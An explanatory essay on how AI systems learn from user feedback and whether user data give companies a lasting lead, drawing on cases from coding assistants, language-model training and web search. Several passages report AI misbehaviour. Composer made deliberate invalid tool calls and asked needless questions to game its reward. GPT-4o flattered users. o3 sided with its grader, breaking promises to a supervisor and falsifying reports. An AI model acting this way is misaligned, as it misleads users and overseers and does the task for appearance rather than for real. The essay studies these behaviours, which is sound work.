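The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A valid attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call is discarded and doesn't affect training. Training therefore makes valid attempts less likely, and invalid calls become more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

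In the other case, Composer learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it could put off a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking too many, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

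In both cases Composer had learned to earn zero instead of a negative reward. Tab can also earn zero by showing nothing, but its designers wanted it to use that option. The reward alone doesn't show whether avoiding a task is a good decision or a hack, because that depends on what users need.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are more likely in live training but also easier to notice. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work does not get done. The argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, because the user can see the failure. Complaints offer less protection when users like the behaviour that causes the problem.

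### Users who liked flattery

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI also suspects other changes in the update, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

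Users' approval then misled OpenAI a second time. The people who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the automatic tests looked good, though none measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over such problems even when A/B results are good.

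OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt to read. If someone follows bad advice and regrets it a month later, the rating does not change. Bad code is more likely to be caught, because it may fail to run or a colleague may reject it.

### Longer tasks

At the time Cursor described its live training, most Composer users reacted to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background and to get feedback from the user only every few hours or less often. If a programmer who used to judge 12 edits an hour instead judges one finished piece of work after three hours, Cursor gets one reaction instead of 36.

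A single reaction to the finished work should be more reliable, because the user can see whether all of it works. An edit that looks sensible by itself may prove useless once the rest of the feature is in place. But a single reaction is harder to learn from. If an agent takes 200 steps and the result is wrong, one bad rating does not show which step caused the failure. *Echo* describes the same difficulty for projects that last days or weeks, where many suggestions may have contributed to the final code.

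Delay also makes it harder to keep data on-policy. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the user judges the work after the model that began it has been replaced. Cursor would have to update less often, or learn from older data and accept the risks that Jackson and colleagues describe.

When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, it tried correcting the specific step where the model made a mistake rather than the whole task. If the model called a tool that did not exist, the developers inserted a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools. They recorded how the model responded with the hint, then trained it to respond the same way without it.

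Developers can also train models on artificial tasks with automatic checks instead of waiting for users. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer run of reinforcement learning that gave extra weight to problems taking many hours. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and groups of AI agents built the practice environment. This method produces many clear outcomes, but the checks can be wrong or incomplete. Cursor found more reward hacking in Composer 2.5 after training it on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor.

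### Limits on the use of customers' data

A company can learn from its users' work only if they allow it, and the rules differ between products. Cursor promises never to train on a customer's code while Privacy Mode is on. If the customer turns it off, the company may train on code, prompts and the user's actions in the editor, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. An agent can therefore work all day for a customer with Privacy Mode on, without anyone approving each edit, and add nothing to Cursor's training data.

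Other companies have made such data easier to collect by changing the default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on what individual Copilot users typed and received, along with the surrounding code, unless they opted out. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic made a similar change to its Claude chatbot in 2025. The company had previously trained on conversations only if users opted in.

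GitHub found that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages after it began training on interactions from Microsoft employees, and it expected data from a wider range of users to help further. But its new rules exclude customers on the Business and Enterprise plans. The data will therefore contain relatively little from large companies, whose code may differ from that of students and hobbyists, so a model trained on this data could be weaker for the customers who pay most.

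Tencent's results suggest that such gaps need not be serious. The company trained its model on data from its own cloud staff. Among outside users, the model's acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the version without the staff's data. The rate improved for all six main programming languages. A company may therefore be able to collect much of the data it needs from its own employees rather than from customers who would prefer to keep their code private.

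## Language models: fixed data against the model's own answers

The models behind coding assistants such as Composer first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. The text often leaves out what happened afterwards. A page of advice on fixing a tap, for instance, seldom records whether the tap stopped dripping. Developers then train the model further on examples, judgements of its answers, or its own attempts at tasks.

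### How much prediction can teach

Some critics of Gwern's essay argue that prediction on static data is the best way to turn computing power into intelligence, and that agency adds little. They accept that people will build useful agents and don't insist that a human approve every action, but they expect the intelligence to come from a very large static model, with a little extra training to adapt it to a purpose. They cite GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and say pretraining accounted for 99.9% of the computing.

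That share of computing may be much lower in later systems such as Composer 2. It is also a poor measure of how much each stage adds to a model's abilities. A better test is to measure how much a single pretrained model improves when it learns from its own answers.

Static data can teach more than facts. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a system can learn a strategy of experimenting from records alone, if it can act after training. For example, a record might show people flipping one switch at a time to find out which one controls a lamp. A model that copies them can learn the procedure and use it on switches that aren't in the record, but it still has to flip them to get the answer. Explanations in the data help. But the researchers warn that active learning can be much more effective, and they expect models that get further training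 by acting to develop more robust strategies.

### Fixed pairs against fresh answers

Preference training allows a closer comparison, because developers can use the same human judgements with or without new answers from the model. People pick the better of two answers to a request. In the offline method, developers train the language model directly on these pairs. In the online method, they first train a second network, the preference model, to predict people's choices. The language model then writes new pairs of answers, and the preference model picks the better answer in each.

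Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two methods using the same training objective. For each pair, the objective depends on

m = log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − log [π(l)/π₀(l)],

where w is the winning answer and l the losing one, π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Training pushes m towards a fixed positive target. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, m is log 4, or about 1.39.

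Online training reached a higher peak in quality than training on fixed data on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and general chat. A larger model judged the answers in place of people. Online training used no extra information about what people prefer, because its preference model had learned from the same pairs. With both methods, quality eventually fell as training continued, because the models were optimising an imperfect measure of quality.

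Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap.

- Coverage. They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new copy of the starting model on them, much as the tandem experiment gave a passive agent an active one's data. This helped little except on the chat dataset, where the copy came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

- Quality. They trained offline on pairs written by the finished online model, which were much better answers. The result was only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs that included answers from the starting model worked better.

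- Skill at judging. The offline models could pick the winner in 60 to 70% of the original pairs, while the online models did no better than chance. The online models still wrote better answers.

- The training objective. When the models simply copied the winner of each pair, a gap remained on most datasets. Shuffled online answers now worked about as well as online training, so coverage explained more of the gap in this case.

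- Size. Larger models narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

The formula suggests one way offline training can go wrong, because m is also 1.39 if the winner's probability halves and the loser's falls to an eighth. The model has then learned to tell the two answers apart but is less likely to write either, and the lost probability may go to worse answers that appear in none of the pairs. Winning answers did become less likely in these experiments, most sharply in offline training. In online training, the model soon writes the answers that have become more likely, and the preference model judges them.

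These models were small, and the experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Tang and colleagues also pointed out that the two methods overlap, because offline training on repeatedly updated data is in effect online training.

### How often to refresh the data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured how often the data need updating in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers and varied how many training steps they ran before switching to the latest version of the model to generate new answers. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the answers.

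The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, which uses a version of GPT-4 to judge answers to general requests. A dash means no result was reported.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| New version every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
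| New version every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| New version every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps closed the whole gap between offline and fully online training on Math500 and about 90% of it on NuminaMath. On general requests, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable, but updating every 10 steps closed 95% of the gap on AlpacaEval. The best interval therefore depends on the task.

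The offline model also learned from answers that an earlier version of itself had written, so its disadvantage came from using old data. A developer can therefore collect a large batch of answers, wait for the judgements and still get most of the benefit. This matters for advisers because they often receive feedback slowly. The models in these experiments only wrote answers, as an adviser does, and still gained a great deal from learning from their own answers.

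The reward limited what the models learned. For general requests, it came from a network that predicted people's preferences and tended to favour longer answers. Online training on those requests alone lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on general requests and maths problems together, the score rose to 57.3% without any loss on general requests.

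### DeepSeek-R1 and answers that a program can check

Rewards can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train its R1-Zero model, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from a pretrained model and gave it no human examples of how to reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the checks included comparing the final answer with a known one and running the model's code. The reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

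The model writes a group of answers to each question. In the simplest version of the method, each answer's advantage is

its reward − the group's average reward.

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

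On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. This fivefold improvement without any new human solutions is strong evidence that training after pretraining can substantially improve a model's abilities.

The critics are still right that pretraining matters. The method works only if the model sometimes finds a correct answer, and pretraining had already brought its accuracy to 15.6%. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring out.

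R1-Zero also had weaknesses that its reward did not correct. It mixed English with Chinese, was hard to read and did poorly at general writing. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning. The examples alone raised the score on a test of following instructions from 46.6% to 71.7%, but AIME accuracy was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. Reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%. DeepSeek then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, including the best of its own answers, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would prefer. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

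### Copying another model's experience

A model can also benefit from experience that another model gathered. In *distillation*, developers train one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce another's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that small models gained more from copying R1's outputs than from their own reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is that a small model seldom solves a hard problem. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of including a correct one, so it learns nothing from most groups. A worked solution from a larger model shows it a successful approach at once. Training on these solutions is imitation learning, but the larger model that produced them learned by trial and error.

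Distillation weakens the case that a company's own experience gives it a lasting lead. DeepSeek published R1 and several distilled models, so rivals could benefit from its training without repeating it. A company that keeps its model private still has to show customers the model's answers, which a rival can collect and train on. The company can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning or forbidding the practice in its terms of use. It also keeps a head start, since rivals can copy only what its model can already do.

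### Agents that see what their actions do

Many agent tasks have no automatic check like those in mathematics. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled it in correctly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tested whether an agent can learn from the results of its actions without any reward.

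Zhang and colleagues started with expert demonstrations. At each step, the agent tried several actions of its own and recorded what happened next. The researchers used these records in two ways. In one, they trained the agent to predict the result of each action. In the other, the agent compared its own actions and their results with the expert's choice, wrote an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and learned from that.

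Both methods improved on plain imitation for all three models and in all eight environments. The table shows success rates for the largest model (8 billion parameters) on five of the tasks.

| Task | Imitation | Predicting results | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
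| Customer service | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Browsing websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the shopping task, an agent trained on an eighth of the demonstrations plus its own experience did better than one trained on all the demonstrations alone. Seeing the results of its own actions was essential. When the agent instead wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, and learned from those, its success rate in shopping fell to 25.0%, far below plain imitation.

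Where a reward was available, using it helped much more. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained agent's success rate in shopping from 47.3% to 80.5%. It reached 91.4% when it started from the agent that had learned to predict results, so early experience still gave a lead of about 11 points. Reinforcement learning worked worst when it started from the original model without any demonstrations. Human demonstrations therefore gave the agent a much better start, even though it learned things from its own actions that it could not have learned from them.

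### Consequences that arrive weeks later

A shopping agent sees the next web page immediately, but the effects of business decisions can take weeks to appear. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a simulated wholesale business in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for 90 days. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant gradually orders less. If a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show how much customers would have bought.

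Only three of 16 leading models made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Over 90 days, the rule earned $6,412, GPT-6 Astra earned $7,749, and a program based on expert practice earned $10,795. The models often failed to act on what they had noticed. Poor deliveries drove customers away in 323 runs, and the models wrote down the connection in 21.4% of them. In only 3.7% of the 323 runs, they also protected all their customers within three days by paying for emergency stock to fill any shortfall.

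Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on this problem. They restored the simulated business to its state on a day late in a leading model's recorded run and let the smaller model continue four times from there. Each continuation received a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise. All four had the same history and faced the same random events, so it was easier to tell whether the model's decisions had changed the result.

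After training on only 64 of these continuations, the model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run in a business it had not trained on, compared with 5.8 before training. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 runs, down from three. Training made the model more consistent, but it still lost money overall. Its average result improved by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the improvement could be due to chance.

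Copying the leading models' actions failed. The researchers trained another open model on 65,235 recorded actions from profitable runs. It became much better at predicting the recorded actions, but it broke down before the end in 17 of 24 tests and never beat the recorded run. The researchers suspect the actions were hard to copy because the records left out the leading models' private reasoning. If so, a company can protect much of its lead on long tasks by keeping that reasoning hidden. However, the model that failed was older and had less helpful instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of practice.

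### Feedback from users who cannot see the result

An agent at work may have to rely on its users to tell it how well it did. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with very small language models that worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. He ran 127 trials, some covering a simulated year.

In an online shop, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week when the judge had access to the true outcome. In the only trial of this kind that lasted a year, the score stayed near that level. When the model judged its own work with help from the user's comments, its score peaked at about 52 and fell to 5 by the end of the year. Most of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, so the results may not apply to subtler skills.

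Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge attempts from users' reactions. One version counted polite thanks after a failure as approval. Three of its five trials collapsed after the first night, because the shopping model had learned from attempts in which it bought nothing. A stricter version judged an attempt only once the user gave a clear verdict, and four of its five trials stayed close to the best results for two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the accepted attempts were failures. The stricter version was accepting only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

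The last test was a customer-service task in which customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. The judge generally interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training on the judge's verdicts reduced the share of test tasks that the larger of the two models completed from 23% to 4%. Even training on true outcomes reduced it to 13%, perhaps because most of the model's successes were in airline bookings and it got worse at other tasks.

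### Models that side with the grader

Even an accurate reward can teach a model to pursue the reward itself. A model that pursues helpfulness and one that pursues its grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing models' beliefs about their graders. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The model is "reward-seeking" to the extent that each copy follows its grader's stated preference.

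They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in some tests and weak or mixed in others.

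One test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The difference between the columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The change was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, but found none adequate. OpenAI's released models also receive safety training, so the percentages do not measure how often those models would break a promise.

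This problem comes from training on graded results, so an adviser trained the same way could have it too. Requiring a person's approval might not solve it, because a reward-seeking adviser could learn to give advice that looks right to the person who approves it.

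## Web search: what a rival gains from more user data

A company that learns faster than its rivals has an advantage only until they match what it has learned. In Go, rivals can catch up by generating their own games, and in language models they can do so partly by copying a stronger model's answers. Companies that hope for a data flywheel expect their users' data to be harder to replace. Much of the evidence on this comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market.

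Like a news recommender, a search engine only advises. It can still have a data flywheel because it records how people respond to its suggestions.

### How clicks improve a ranking

1. A person types a query, and the engine shows a ranked list of pages.

2. The engine records which page the person opens and whether they come back to the list to try another. Coming back suggests that the first page did not help.

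3. The engine adds this to its earlier records for the same query and for similar ones.

4. If people often leave the top page and settle on the third, the engine moves the third page up for later searchers.

For a popular query, even a small engine soon has enough records to rank pages reliably. If one page satisfies 60% of the people who open it and another satisfies 40%, an engine with 1,000 records for each page will almost never rank them in the wrong order, and a rival with 100 records for each will do so only about 0.2% of the time. For a rarer query, the leader might have 100 records for each page and the rival 10. The rival then gets the order wrong about 19% of the time, even though it has a tenth of the leader's data in both cases.

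Rare queries make up a large share of searches. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) sorted one week of searches made by German users of software from Cliqz, a small Munich search engine.

| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches in the week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
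| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The two rarest groups of queries accounted for 74% of searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing over a year were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times. The two figures are based on different definitions of a rare query, and rarity also depends on the size of the engine. A query that a small engine receives once a week may reach Google hundreds of times.

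### The effect of diminishing returns

How far behind a smaller rival falls depends on how quickly errors decline as data grow. Suppose the error rate is proportional to

n^(−b),

where n is the amount of data and b sets the speed of learning. If b is 1/2, error falls with the square root of the data, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's data has √10, or about 3.2, times the error. If b is 1/10, error falls with the tenth root, and the rival has only about 1.26 times the error. When the leader gives a bad first result in 5% of searches, the rival does so in about 16% under the first rule and 6.3% under the second.

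Slow learning also means that closing the remaining gap takes much more data. To halve its error, a company needs four times as much data if b is 1/2 and 1,024 times as much if b is 1/10. When learning is slow, the leader therefore has a small advantage that neither side can easily change by collecting more of the same data.

A flywheel also depends on whether a better product attracts more users. Suppose that the data from 100 new users improve the product enough to attract another 100g users, whose data attract others in turn. The company ends up with

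100 / (1 − g)

new users in all. That is 200 if g is 0.5, but only 101 if g is 0.01. If g were 1 or more, growth would continue until something else limited it, and one company might take the whole market.

### Evidence from Yahoo and Cliqz

Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, studied about 80 million Yahoo searches from 32 days in 2010. They counted a search as successful if the person's last click was on the top result, ignoring searches that ended on an advertisement. Results improved as more people entered the same query, but each additional search helped less.

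They also found that records of individual users made this learning faster. For queries searched 10,000 times in the period, with an initial success rate of 25%, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when users had long search histories and 4.8 points when they had short ones. With more data on each person, an engine can identify earlier searchers with similar interests. The published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), concludes that studies that ignore this interaction may underestimate the advantage of scale.

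The histories were not assigned at random, so people with long histories may have searched for things that were easier to learn about. Schaefer and Sapi also cite an earlier study by Chiou and Tucker, which found no sign that keeping users' data for a shorter time made search results worse.

For an experiment by Klein and colleagues, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries in April 2020 using 12 different amounts of its stored click data, from 0.1% to 100%, without changing its algorithm. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of these queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

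For the three more popular groups of queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, but for the two rarest groups it was still improving when Cliqz used all of its data. The assessors also rated results from Google and Bing. All three engines did about equally well on popular queries, but on rare ones Cliqz was much worse, while Google's quality declined only slightly.

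Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because a real engine with less data would also have trained its algorithm less well. But their method may exaggerate the effect on rare queries. To simulate having 90% of the data, they multiplied every click count by 0.9 and rounded down, so a page with a single click lost it. If they had removed a tenth of the clicks at random, that page would have kept its click nine times out of ten.

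The experiment could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing. Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient.

Lei, Chen and Sen ran a trial at a smaller Chinese search engine that built its search suggestions partly from the market leader's. When the company removed the leader's contribution for some users, the click rate on its suggestions fell by 4.6%, a modest loss for doing without the leader's data.

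### What Bing would gain from Google's data

Bing is much larger than Cliqz was, so it has already made more of the early gains from data. To estimate what it could still gain, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 queries that nobody had entered on Bing during the previous year and tracked how often people clicked the top result over the next year.

The researchers counted only the improvement that they could attribute to changes in the top result, because clicks can also change for other reasons. If a query concerns a news story, for example, the first people to enter it may click more than those who already know the story.

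Each doubling of the number of searches for a query added roughly the same amount to its click rate, the share of searches that led to a click on the top result. The first 5,000 searches raise the rate by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, and going from 300 to 1,900 raises it by an estimated 1.5. With access to Google's data, Bing's overall click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches.

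This is compatible with the Cliqz experiment. If every doubling adds the same amount, an engine with an eighth of Google's data is three doublings behind, and one with a thousandth is about ten behind. A new company could gain much more than Bing from the same records.

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether better results would attract users. They randomly assigned 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers to different offers and recorded their searches through a browser extension.

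- When they asked Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing.

- When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% of Google users accepted. Of those, 33% chose to stay with Bing after the payment ended, and many of them said it was better than they had expected.

- For some of the people who accepted, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These people rated Bing lower, but its market share in the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9.

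The researchers put these results into a model of the American desktop market. Giving Bing access to Google's data left Google's market share at 88.9%, because Bing's results improved only a little and most people never tried them. If people knew how good each engine was, paid attention to their choice and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. The extra data from new users increased the effects of such changes by only about 1%, equivalent to a g of about 0.01 in the earlier formula. On these figures, the flywheel explains very little of Google's lead over Bing.

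Allcott and colleagues call their estimates about data more speculative than their other findings. They had to extrapolate from new queries to popular ones, and their experiment left out phones. Their estimate of the effect of reversing the results was also imprecise, and the effect could have been as large as 9 points. But even when they assumed the strongest response consistent with their data, sharing data mattered much less than getting people to try Bing.

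### The order to share Google's data

An American court gave scale more weight when it ruled against Google in August 2024. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept a monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. In a comparison of 3.7 million different queries, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. He concluded that user data improves every stage of search and that the contracts had kept rivals from getting enough of it.

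These figures measure how much more Google knows about rare queries, not how much a rival's results would improve with the same data. Google argued that the returns from more data diminish quickly, and the estimates for Bing support that argument better than the Cliqz results do.

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Sharma (2026) writes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that Google must share parts of its index of web pages and its data on queries, rankings and users' responses with qualified competitors. It must also license its search results to them, for up to 40% of their queries in the first year and a declining share after that. The judgment lasts six years, and Google may still pay to be the default search engine.

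Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the shared data as a one-time snapshot. A snapshot could help a new engine with rare queries that people keep asking, but not with queries that first appear later. If the new engine attracts few users, it will fall behind again as Google keeps collecting data.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but as of late May Google had not been required to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, privacy safeguards and rules for who qualified. Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal, partly because any sharing was months away. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a pause.

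Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to stop AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving data. The government wants stronger remedies, including an end to Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). In November the technical committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results without being able to use them for "grounding", or basing a model's answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). A week later the appeals court scheduled arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

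The European Union also requires Google to share search data. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) says the European Commission found Google's existing data sharing inadequate because the data had too little detail and the licences were too restrictive. In July 2026 the Commission specified which records of queries, clicks, views and rankings Google must share, and included AI services that offer search. Google has appealed against this too. The records must be anonymous, which could remove some of the most useful ones, since a rare query is more likely to identify the person who typed it.

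### When learning protects a leader

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023), presents a general theory of when a company's customer data protect it from rivals. In their model, companies compete over time and improve their products by learning from customers. The leader's advantage depends on the shape of each company's learning curve, how much data each company already has and what customers expect to happen.

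User data can improve a product through "across-user" learning, in which one customer's data improve it for everyone, or "within-user" learning, in which a customer's data improve it only for that customer. Clicks on a search result help everyone who enters the same query later, while a music service that learns one listener's taste mainly helps that listener.

Suppose an assistant is worth $20 a month to a new customer, and its value rises by $1 a month for six months as it learns the customer's habits, then levels off at $26. A rival's assistant is just as good and learns at the same speed. A new customer loses nothing by choosing the rival, but a long-standing customer who switches loses $6 of value in the first month, $5 in the second and so on, or $21 in total. The rival can win that customer with a discount of slightly more than $21.

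If the value kept rising by $1 a month, the rival would never catch up. A customer who switched after six months would be $6 a month worse off for as long as they used the new assistant. If the learning helped all users instead, the leader would also have an advantage with new customers. The rival could then catch up only by attracting enough customers of its own or getting similar data elsewhere. People may avoid a promising rival if they think too few others will join for it to improve.

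| Who benefits | Learning levels off early | Learning continues for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| All users | A rival needs only enough data to reach the same level | The leader stays ahead with new and existing customers |
| Only the user who supplied the data | Switching costs each customer a little | Existing customers are hard to win, but new ones are not |

Web search fits mainly in the first row, with popular queries on the left and rare ones further to the right. Personal histories add some within-user learning, but Klein and colleagues cite a German study which found that Google seldom personalised its results.

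Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people in most cases "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". They also argue, in *Data-enabled learning*, that forcing a leader to share data can leave customers worse off. One possible reason is that companies sometimes offer low prices to attract users whose data they want, and have less reason to do so if rivals will get the same data.

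### Records of agents' work

The search studies measured clicks, not the results of long tasks, so applying these conditions to AI agents requires some inference. An agent's records are probably harder for a rival to obtain than search records. Cliqz could collect people's queries and clicks on Google and Bing through software in their browsers. A useful record of an agent's work may include the request, the files it read, each command, the errors, the user's corrections and whether the result lasted. Much of this is inside the customer's systems. The finished work is a poor substitute for the full record, as GitHub found with completed code changes.

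However, a customer who has these records may be free to give them to a rival, and may forbid the original agent's developer to train on them. The rival can also pay people to do similar tasks, have its agent practise in simulation, or collect data from its own staff. Data from Tencent's staff improved its coding assistant for outside users too.

Learning may level off early for routine tasks, as it does for popular queries. Unusual tasks are more like rare queries, and a large company could see many more of them than a smaller rival. The robot results offer some support for this, since success at packing phones kept rising as the fleet grew beyond 16 robots.

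Even a small lead can matter on a long task. Suppose the leader's agent makes a fatal error in 1% of steps, and a rival has a tenth of the data. Over 100 steps, the leader succeeds about 37% of the time. The rival succeeds about 28% of the time if error falls with the tenth root of the data, and only 4% if it falls with the square root. If the leader's error rate were 0.1%, the leader would succeed about 90% of the time, and the rival about 88% or 73%. The advantage shrinks as agents become more reliable, unless customers give them longer tasks.

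Agents may also learn in both of the ways Hagiu and Wright describe. Learning to use a common payroll program could help every customer, while learning how one company approves its invoices would help only that company. This company-specific learning could make customers reluctant to switch to a rival's equally capable agent. But if the agent keeps what it has learned in written notes that the customer can export, a new supplier could start with most of that knowledge.
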